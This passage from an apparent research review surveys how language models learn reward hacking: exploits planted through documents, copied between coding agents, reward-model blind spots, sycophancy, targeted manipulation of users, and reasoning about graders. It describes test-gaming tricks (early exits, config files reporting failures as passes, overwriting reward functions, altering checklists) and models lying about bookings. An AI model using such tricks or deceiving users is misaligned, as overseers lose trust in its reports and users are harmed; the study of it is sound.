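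Hu and colleagues also tested a much rarer and more serious exploit. They showed Haiku the code that would grade its programs, including comments about a flaw that let a program replace the test. Before this test, the model had a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. It tried to replace the test in 0.02% of cases when it had not trained on the documents, and in 0.09% when it had trained on the first set. At 256 rollouts per step, an attempt would appear about every 20 steps at the lower rate and every four steps at the higher rate. Only the model trained on the first set succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

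More realistic training on assistant behaviour brought these attempts back to about zero, but the documents could still affect later learning. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to be helpful, after which the models showed very little reasoning about reward. The researchers then trained these models in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All the models hacked more, but those that had trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward substantially more than the others. Two models with similar starting rates may therefore respond differently to the same rewards.

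### Giving a model the knowledge before training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know whether models that learn to game their tests also start to misbehave on unrelated tasks. They needed models that had found the exploits, so they used both documents and prompts to tell models about them. They then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, according to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

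Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without help from documents or prompts. This account is second-hand and includes no figures.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. A program could exploit their tests by returning an object that compares equal to anything, exiting with a success code before the tests checked it, or adding a configuration file that made the testing software report failures as passes. The researchers trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 documents describing these exploits.

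The documents taught the models about the exploits, but the models mostly did not become more likely to use them unless a prompt mildly encouraged it. During reinforcement learning without any hints, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Even for Olmo, the researchers had to encourage exploration by using larger groups of rollouts and changing a setting so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster.

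Describing the exploits in the prompt worked better. All four models learned to use them under most of the training settings, even though the prompt asked them not to. A prompt shows the model the exploit on every attempt, whereas a model that has only read about it must recall it while solving a problem. Listing forbidden exploits in the prompt may therefore make a model more likely to learn them during training.

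*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of whether documents make a difference. The team, based at Meta, trained four open models on about 47,000 documents that described the same three exploits as misaligned behaviour, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations with any mention of the exploits removed. After 500 steps of GRPO, all four models had learned to exploit the tests, although Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so later and less often.

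For two of the models, the researchers also trained versions with only the documents or only reinforcement learning. These versions rarely passed the flawed tests. Exploiting the tests would have been easier than solving these difficult problems, so neither treatment alone seems to have taught the models to cheat reliably. Although the documents condemned cheating, they made it likely enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

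### Exploits that a model has only read about

The result that is hardest to explain by exploration comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which a model adopted exploits that earned no reward. Anthropic researchers made up 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in every recipe. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 documents in which a fictional Oxford study had discovered these biases. The probability the model gave to the right answers on a multiple-choice test about the documents rose from 42% to 90%.

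The researchers next taught the model to act on 47 of the biases. They prompted it to aim for a high reward-model score and to plan its answers in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the prompt and the plans, and fine-tuned the model on about 74,000 of the resulting answers. Finally, they trained it for 100 steps with reinforcement learning, using a simulated reward for the same 47 biases.

The researchers held back the other five biases, which included adding a verse about the task to the end of a poem and telling users to call 911 at the end of legal discussions. They filtered out fine-tuning examples where any of the five could apply, and the simulated reward did not count these biases. The table shows how often the model acted on a bias when it had the opportunity.

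| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, the rate for the held-out biases reached only 20%, so most of the increase came from what the model had read. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, notes that the only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly.

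The trained model also acted on biases it first encountered in its prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, including one about a newly discovered preference for code blocks. When asked about a different article, the model sometimes added a needless code block to its answer. It did this more often when the article about the preference attributed it to reward models rather than to people such as mathematicians or academic reviewers.

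Turner's account of reward is compatible with this result. If a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the model chose chocolate partly because it had learned that reward models favour chocolate, the reward also strengthens the model's tendency to use what it has learned about reward models' preferences. That tendency then applies to every other bias the model has learned about. A summariser that is rewarded for adding irrelevant citations, and has learned that its raters never open links, might start inventing references before it has been rewarded for one.

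This shows that a model does not need a separate lucky sample for each exploit. It is weaker evidence that knowledge alone leads to exploitation. After training on the documents, the model had most of the knowledge it needed to exploit the held-out biases, but its rate of doing so had risen only from 17% to 20%, which is within the margin of error. This rate may be low because the researchers put a special tag in front of each document to keep the model from imitating the documents in conversation. Without the tag, the documents alone raised the rates.

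The fine-tuning examples also showed the model behavior it would otherwise have had to find through exploration, because they came from a model instructed to pursue a high score. When Marks and colleagues skipped these examples, the model almost never acted on any of the biases, which led to what they call "poor exploration". They had to switch to the version trained on documents without the tag. Reinforcement learning then made the model act on the held-out biases more often too. The examples were therefore unnecessary, provided the model already acted on some of the biases often enough to earn rewards.

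The researchers had found a few fine-tuning examples in which the model acted on held-out biases, and these might have taught it the behaviour directly. The model also generalised when they skipped the fine-tuning examples, so it can do so without them. But an answer could still contain both a trained and a held-out bias, and the reward for the first would then also reinforce the second.

Other features of this training make a similar effect less likely in an ordinary run. The model was rewarded for 47 of the 52 biases it knew about, whereas a real model might find only one or two exploits before its developer noticed. The simulated reward also gave no credit for good answers, because a real reward model would have penalised the biases. Training therefore did little to favour honest answers over exploits, and the researchers stopped it early because the model's answers were becoming incoherent.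 The held-out behaviours were also not rare, since the original model produced them 17% of the time.

Besides listing the biases, the documents explicitly discussed AI systems that aim to please reward models, as one of the researchers confirmed in a comment under the shorter account. The model could therefore have learned how such systems behave as well as what their evaluators prefer, much as Haiku did from the documents about Claude.

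### How an exploit spreads from one agent to another

Developers increasingly have several AI agents share code and plans on the same programming project. An agent that has learned an exploit can then pass it to one that has never trained with a flawed evaluator. Hu and colleagues at Meta tested this with two of the models they had trained to exploit tests. One mainly added the configuration file, and the other mainly exited early.

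In the simplest test, a second agent saw three, five or ten programs that the first agent had written for other problems, with a note that each had passed the automatic grader. The second agent then wrote a solution to a new problem. The researchers counted a solution as an exploit only if it contained one of the three known tricks, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. The table gives the exploit rates when the second agent saw ten programs.

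| Second agent | Rate after seeing the configuration file | Rate after seeing the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When the example programs came from a model trained with reinforcement learning but without the documents, Claude Opus 4.7 never used an exploit. The configuration file probably spread more easily because it looks like a normal part of a project's testing set-up, whereas an early exit has no obvious purpose. Weaker models may have failed to recognise or reproduce the trick. GPT-5.5 was capable of it, so its low rate more likely reflects its safety training. But it still used an exploit in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt had failed and it could retry with the error message.

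Agents also passed on exploits in plain language. When the first agent wrote only a plan and a second agent wrote the code, every model the researchers tested used an exploit at least occasionally. Almost none did when the plans came from a clean version of the same planner.

An exploit can also persist after the agent that introduced it has left. In one experiment, each agent in a chain saw programs that the previous agent had written and that had passed the flawed tests. The researchers show that while an exploit is rare among these programs, its share grows at each step by a factor of

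R = kθ / u

where k is the number of programs that each agent sees, θ is the chance that it copies the exploit when one of them contains it, and u is the share of problems that it solves honestly when none do. Suppose an agent sees five programs and copies the exploit 10% of the time. If it solves 25% of the problems honestly, R is 2 and the exploit's share doubles at each step. If it solves 80%, R is about 0.6 and the exploit dies out. As in reinforcement learning, honest solutions compete with the exploit.

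On hard problems, later agents in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents used the early exit more often. They also added comments justifying it, which became more persuasive with each step. Qwen3-235B used an exploit 87% of the time when given programs from the sixth agent, compared with 16% when given programs from the original source.

The second agent's weights don't change, so it is more likely to exploit the tests only while the other agent's work is in its prompt. This tendency could become permanent if a developer trained agents with reinforcement learning while they shared code, because exploits would appear among the rollouts from the first step. A developer might also fine-tune a model on shared programs that had passed the tests, as Khalifa and colleagues did with o4-mini's solutions. The Meta researchers tested neither possibility.

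### What happens to the delay

These routes mainly shorten the search phase. The contaminated examples in *Countdown-Code* nearly eliminated it, and another agent's code can do the same for an agent that readily copies what it sees. The documents about Claude increased the rate of attempts to replace the test about 4.5-fold, which would shorten the average wait for the first attempt by the same factor. Training still has to reinforce the exploit faster than honest answers. That may explain why Llama 3.1 8B kept solving problems honestly after seeing the same examples that led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat.

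Experimenters plant exploits partly because models can have trouble finding them. The difficulty that Anthropic reportedly had with Claude, and the "poor exploration" of its Haiku model, suggest that some models rarely stumble on exploits in runs of ordinary length, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation until they seeded their policy. But researchers also plant exploits for convenience, because they want to know in advance which one to look for and because long runs are impractical.

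Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 (a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), on varied, flawed programming tasks without telling them about any exploits. With the help of a curriculum, both models found their first exploits fairly easily. The researchers had designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. They replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

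In the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, GPT-OSS 120B was one of the models that failed to learn any exploit, even after training on documents that described three working ones. How hard an exploit is to find therefore depends on the model, the tasks and the training method. Kimi, which started with a lower propensity to exploit than GPT-OSS, never found an exploit on one set of tasks, even though the set-up was favourable.

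Once one model has found an exploit, its answers, its code or a written account of the discovery can make the exploit more likely in many others. The objection also overlooks this, because it assumes that each model has to find an exploit for itself. In *Countdown-Code*, o4-mini had already found the exploits, and a standard filter let them through to models that mostly did not find them on their own. Such spread is most plausible for well-known tricks that researchers have often described in public, such as tampering with tests, and less plausible for a blind spot that belongs to one company's raters. If nobody has written down that these raters never open the links, a model must either work that out or invent a reference by chance.

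## Human raters and reward models trained on their judgements

When the summariser does invent a reference, the score will usually come from a reward model trained on people's ratings, not from a person. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a policy against such a model. The policy mostly searches for errors in the reward model, which a person may or may not make.

### Two stages of search

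In the first stage, raters look at pairs of summaries and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give each summary a score R, so that a rater should prefer summary A to summary B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) call standard in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a rater should choose response A about 88% of the time if it scores two points higher than response B.

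Suppose the developer pays for 100,000 comparisons. They contain 200,000 summaries, so an exploit with a propensity of one in 100,000 appears about twice, with a 14% chance that it never appears. Two comparisons hardly affect the reward model, whichever summaries the raters prefer, so its score for the exploit depends almost entirely on how it generalises from other summaries.

If raters tend to choose summaries with more citations, the reward model learns to score citations highly. It receives only the text and can't open links, so it will probably score a realistic invented reference about as highly as a real one, even though no rater has approved an invented one. Stricter raters might not help much. If they opened every link, they would mark down two summaries out of 200,000, and the reward model would learn little from that unless ordinary summaries contained similar faults. The reward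 model could therefore have this blind spot even if the raters made no mistakes. The dispute over whether one rater mistake in 10,000 is enough to teach a model to cheat leaves out this possibility.

The second stage is much larger. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs at Meta of about 10,000 steps, with a batch size of 128 and four candidate responses per prompt. If the batch counts prompts, that is about 5.1 million responses, or 25 times as many as the raters in the example saw. An exploit with a propensity of one in 100,000 would appear about once every 195 steps, or 51 times over the whole run, and only the reward model would score those responses.

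### Errors that people do not share

A search of this size also turns up outputs that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports what seems to be such a case from Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of the chat model, each time collecting new ratings, mainly from trained annotators, updating the reward models and retraining the chat model. It then compared most of the released versions with their predecessors in week-long trials on real users.

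On conversations from user traffic, the reward model typically scored a successful version's responses higher than the previous version's 50% to 65% of the time. For version 12 the rate was 70.7%, but engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the chatbot, fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testers, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement rose again in the next three versions.

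The annotators did not rate engagement, so part of the gap could come from a difference between annotators and users. But the disagreement between the two sets of conversations suggests an error in the reward model itself.

### What repeated rating corrects

Exploits that were rare in the first set of ratings can be common in new ratings collected from the trained policy. If the first round of training raises the rate of invented references from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the next 100,000 comparisons will contain about 2,000 of them. Raters who notice the problem will then give the reward model plenty of evidence against it, so repeated rating can correct errors that only the reward model makes. But it will reinforce errors that the raters make too, because raters who never open the links and who like well-cited summaries will give the reward model plenty of evidence in favour of invented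 references.

Wolf and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained for 6,000 steps in each of four rounds. Before each round, the researchers collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions. The small reward models became harder to exploit each round, especially when they learned from all the preferences so far, not only the latest. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

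The experiment could not show the reward model learning a human blind spot, because the simulated rater's judgements were also used as the ground truth and so could never be wrong.

### Answers that persuade human evaluators

The best-known experiment on whether this kind of training produces answers that fool real people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It distinguishes three rewards: the true reward (whether an answer is correct), the human reward (whether a person with limited time approves it) and the proxy reward used in training. The policy receives only the proxy reward, so to fool people it must learn something that also works on evaluators it did not encounter in training.

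The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to solve programming problems. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, the proxy reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. This proxy agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

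The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and ten students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they did not know whether an output came from before or after training. They approved outputs from after training more often, though these were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and proxy reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
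|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, wrong answers about passages contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators therefore accepted a larger share of wrong outputs as training went on, and exposure measured before training would not reflect this increase. Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem in their work on language-model judges because their exploits were fixed strings, which could not become more persuasive.

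A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. It reports that the training code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could reinforce almost nothing but persuasiveness. This resembles the hard mathematics problems on which exploits spread because honest attempts rarely earned a reward.

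Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using the newer Llama 3.1, full passages and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original exploitation entirely to the missing passages, but this last run suggests that the change of model or the added reasoning mattered too.

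Wen's team said that the limited information was deliberate, since human judges in earlier work had not seen whole stories either. However, those judges had other aids, and the evaluators in the 2024 study did receive the passage. The re-examination covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. The 2024 study is still good evidence that a policy can learn, from a proxy alone, to write wrong answers that more people accept, but it is weak evidence that this happens when the policy can also get its reward by answering correctly.

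### Feedback from users

Companies also train models on the reactions of their users, which are free and far more plentiful than paid ratings. Users tend to prefer sycophantic responses, which flatter them and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Agreement is so common in ordinary responses that a policy needs almost no exploration to find it.

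OpenAI met this problem in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had done well in automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28.

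OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, sycophancy had been kept down by a competing reward rather than by the difficulty of finding it. The company could not separate the effect of user ratings from the effects of the other changes, and it gave no figures for how quickly sycophancy grew during training.

Han and colleagues report how often an exploit learned from real users' reactions appeared. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can add a heart to a message, which they do for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict hearts. They then trained three policies on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts.

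| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, most often when the user had typed gibberish or given no clear instruction. Most of the gain in hearts probably came from a warmer tone, since "bye" remained rare. The exploit started at 0.72%, common enough for the reward model to have been trained on thousands of examples, so it was not hard to find.

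### Exploits aimed at a few users

Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, so it can exploit only the errors that many of them share. A user's messages may reveal much more. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly sampled conversations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had another language model play the users and rate the responses, and trained Llama towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst.

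In one environment, a booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the user wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the policy learned to give it. The starting model had been safe in nearly all cases and could explore only by random sampling, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues suggest that slight changes to harmless responses already earned more reward. If so, training could reach an extreme response through small steps, each fairly likely, without having to sample that response from the starting model.

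The researchers then made only 2% of users in the second environment easy to manipulate, and described those users' characters in the prompt. The policy learned to encourage harm with these users and to behave well with almost everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. An average propensity would not reveal this targeting either, because a behaviour that appears in 1% of all conversations could appear in half of those with the vulnerable 2%.

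Blocking one exploit sometimes led to another. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the policy stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

All of these users were language models following instructions, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They considered repeated training on real people too costly and ethically difficult, and cited the study by Wen's team as supporting evidence. Carroll, one of the two lead researchers on the Williams study, later co-wrote the critical re-examination of Wen's.

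Live users sometimes provide the reward in commercial products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. They report two exploits, neither of which fooled a person. The training system discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues corrected the reward in both cases, and argue that such cheating is easier to notice with real users than in a simulated environment. That is plausible when the exploit leaves the user with unfinished work, but less so when the user enjoys it, as with GPT-4o.

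A model can also change which tasks it receives. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot could raise its score by suggesting easy follow-up tasks or discouraging hard ones, without answering any given request better.

### Which errors spread to new cases

A policy that finds an evaluator's error on one prompt can sometimes exploit the same error on others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to examine which errors spread. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions and earned 1 if the evaluator accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Most of the evaluators were language models without access to the right answers.

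When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy mostly memorised it for that one question. On the training questions, the judge that had trained a policy rewarded its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Wrongly rejected answers had a much wider effect. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After 120 steps, the model answered "I don't know" to 98% of questions about other former capitals, which it had known and which had not appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of these questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

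To test the cause, Yue and Vance took a judge's verdicts from a more lenient setting and changed only the 12 about former states. The policy refused 5% of unseen questions about former capitals when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The questions behind those 12 verdicts supplied only about 490 of the 30,720 rollouts in a run. Using a panel of five judges did not prevent the refusals, because the judges were uncertain about the same questions.

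Preferences about the form of an answer also spread. Training with an evaluator that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this. The summariser's habit of adding impressive references is a matter of form, so it might spread to new topics too. A false claim that a rater happened to believe would be more likely to stay confined to summaries of its own document. Wrong rejections could also do harm, because if raters mark down summaries that admit a gap in the evidence, the policy may stop admitting gaps on topics that no rater has seen.

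Yue and Vance did not use human raters or reward models trained on human comparisons. But verdicts set by hand had the same effect as a judge's, which suggests that the pattern of errors matters more than their source.

### How little is known about onset with human raters

Lyu and colleagues, Prime Intellect and the other groups that tracked exploits step by step measured onset times only with language-model judges or automatic checks. The studies of human judgement did not measure onset times. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, Han and colleagues compared reward weights, and Nie and colleagues compared released versions. Williams and colleagues followed behaviour from round to round, but with simulated users.

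One obvious reason is the time human evaluation takes. At three minutes each, judging all 76,800 rollouts in a run like those of Lyu and colleagues would take 3,840 hours, whereas Wen's team used about 150 hours of human evaluation in total. But people would not need to score every rollout to measure onset. A reward model could supply the training reward while people judged 200 outputs from each of 30 checkpoints, which would take 300 hours at the same rate.

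## How planning an answer changes what gets sampled

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In a few lines, a summariser that has never invented a reference could reason that the document does not support the claim, that the raters like citations, and that they never open the links, and so decide to invent one. The model samples this reasoning from the same policy as the answer, so the probability of sampling an exploit depends on both how often the model reasons this way and how often it then acts on that reasoning.

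### Two probabilities in place of one

A rollout from a reasoning model contains a chain of thought, z, followed by an answer. Many different chains can lead to the same exploit, so the exploit's propensity is a sum over all of them:

p = Σ P(z) × P(exploit | z)

P(z) is the probability that the model writes the chain z, and P(exploit | z) is the probability that the answer after it contains the exploit. Nobody can list every chain, but a researcher can sort them by whether they consider how the evaluator works. Let g be the share of chains that do, e the share of those chains that end in the exploit, and u the share of all other chains that end in it. The sum becomes

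p = g × e + (1 − g) × u

Suppose the exploit requires four unlikely choices: keeping an unsupported claim, citing something for it, making up a title and adding believable authors. If the model makes each choice by chance once in 100 times, independently of the others, all four occur together in one rollout in 100 million, so u is 10⁻⁸. Suppose also that the model considers how its raters check citations once in 1,000 rollouts, and that one in 20 of these ends in the exploit. Then g × e is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly every instance of the exploit comes from reasoning about the evaluator.

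With 256 rollouts per step and an acceptance rate of 0.6, the first rewarded exploit now appears after about 130 steps on average, instead of about 650,000. A 300-step run has about a 90% chance of containing at least one. Planning helps this much because a single decision makes all four choices likely together.

The benefit depends on how often the model reasons about its raters. If it considers their habits only once in a million rollouts, the average wait is about 110,000 steps. The model still has to search, but among lines of thought instead of finished answers. This is probably much easier for a pretrained model, because people write about graders and tests far more often than they write out any particular exploit.

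A model can reason about the evaluator without exploiting it. It may note that nobody opens the links and still cite honestly, in which case e is close to zero. When the model does produce an exploit, the reasoning may raise the acceptance rate, since raters are more likely to accept an exploit designed around their habits than one produced by accident.

### One line of reasoning, many exploits

When an exploit earns a reward, GRPO reinforces the whole rollout, including the chain of thought. In the two-outcome model, if g and e are small and each has its own logit, the average update raises both by nearly the same proportion. The rise in e makes only the rewarded exploit more likely, but the rise in g increases the probability of every exploit the model might think of while considering its evaluator.

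Suppose there are ten such exploits, and each follows one in 200 of these chains. Each then has a propensity of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and takes about 1,300 steps on average to earn its first reward. If rewards for a few of them raise g from one in 1,000 to one in 100, all ten become ten times as likely, and the average wait for each one the model has never tried falls to about 130 steps. Something similar may explain why the model that Marks and colleagues rewarded for 47 biases also began to act on five others.

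*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to study when such a general habit would win. It sorts rollouts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it attempts the task directly. If r is the share of reward-seeking rollouts, then

average reward = r × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − r) × (direct skill)

where each skill is the average reward of that kind of rollout. Training raises r when reward-seeking scores better. Each skill also improves with use, and improvements in one environment partly carry over to similar ones.

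In a single environment, the direct approach can win even if it starts behind, as long as it improves quickly. With many environments, a habit that is useful in all of them is reinforced in each one. In the simulations, more varied training could offset a lower starting value of r, and the number of environments needed roughly followed a power law.

This result assumes that reward-seeking has an initial advantage and carries over at least as well as direct skills do. One commenter objected that the model gives reward-seeking no disadvantage. If thinking about reward works only by drawing on skills the model already has for each task, training those skills might work better. The author warns against taking the details of the model too seriously and proposes experiments to measure its quantities in real language models.

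Some evidence comes from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI working with Apollo Research, examines a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. An automatic monitor checked the chains of thought for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario described in the prompt.

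Metagaming became more common during this training, in both difficult engineering tasks and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on any environments of that kind. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

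Yet successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed "very low", so reasoning about the evaluator can become common without exploits becoming common. The model may rarely have tried to act on this reasoning, or the evaluators may have been hard to fool. OpenAI does not distinguish between these explanations.

Thinking about what hidden tests might check is a good way to find bugs in one's own program, so rewarding correct programs could raise g before any exploit has appeared. In the hypothetical case, if these rewards raised g from one in 1,000 to one in ten and e stayed the same, the exploit's propensity would reach 0.5% without the exploit ever being rewarded. But e might well fall, because the same rewards would teach the model to follow such thoughts with honest work.

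The value of g varies greatly with the setting. On an impossible programming task, the monitor found metagaming in 62% of samples near the end of this training. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. OpenAI warns against comparing the last two rates because different models produced them.

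*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that, during capabilities training, the model in its test environment increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward instead of direct instructions. The writer concluded that models could find ways to game their training through exploration more easily than expected, even with the abilities they had by about late 2024.

### Searching within a single episode

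An agent that can act, see the result and try again can search for an exploit within one episode, while its weights stay fixed. Even if it learns nothing from its failures, an agent with ten tries is nearly ten times as likely to produce a rare exploit as an agent with one. If it learns something about the evaluator from each failure, the gain can be much larger.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) measured this gain with several OpenAI models. In one task, a user asked the model to confirm that everything on a checklist was complete before an expensive training run. Some items were the model's own unfinished tasks, so it could earn the reward only by altering the checklist. After each failed attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to improve, and tried again with all of this in its context.

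GPT-4o mini never altered the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of rollouts with reflection. Extra tries alone cannot explain the difference, because zero successes in 10,000 puts the single-attempt rate below about 0.03% (at 95% confidence), so ten independent attempts would succeed in under 0.3% of rollouts. More capable models found the exploit in fewer rounds, and the rate with reflection reached 97% at its highest.

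Fine-tuning can build the results of such a search into the model's weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at a series of tasks, then tested it without reflection. They allowed the same number of output tokens for collecting examples with and without reflection. In two of the three runs that used reflection, the trained model occasionally overwrote its own reward function in a later task it had not trained on. This never happened in the runs that used single attempts.

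The researchers kept only the attempt that succeeded, so the model could learn to produce on its first try an exploit that had originally taken several. But the training experiment was small, with at most 144 examples per task when the model used reflection. Honest work also could not earn the reward, so every training example was an exploit. In most developers' tasks, honest work can earn the reward, so it competes with the search for exploits.

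Agents can also keep searching across several tasks if they remember earlier ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game. The models could browse a simulated file system where the researchers had hidden the answer in a file, and any attempt to read that file counted as a hack. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these ten-game series.

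The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before their first hack. Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again, because it had the file's location in its memory and didn't need to search for it. This resembles how reinforcement learning makes a rewarded exploit more common, but it happened within a few games and without any change to the weights.

A memory and a file system are not enough on their own to make a model hack, since two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this experiment. In separate single games, Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games became harder and honest play became less likely to succeed. Hacking rates also vary between models on *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for agents with tools, from 0% to 13.9%.

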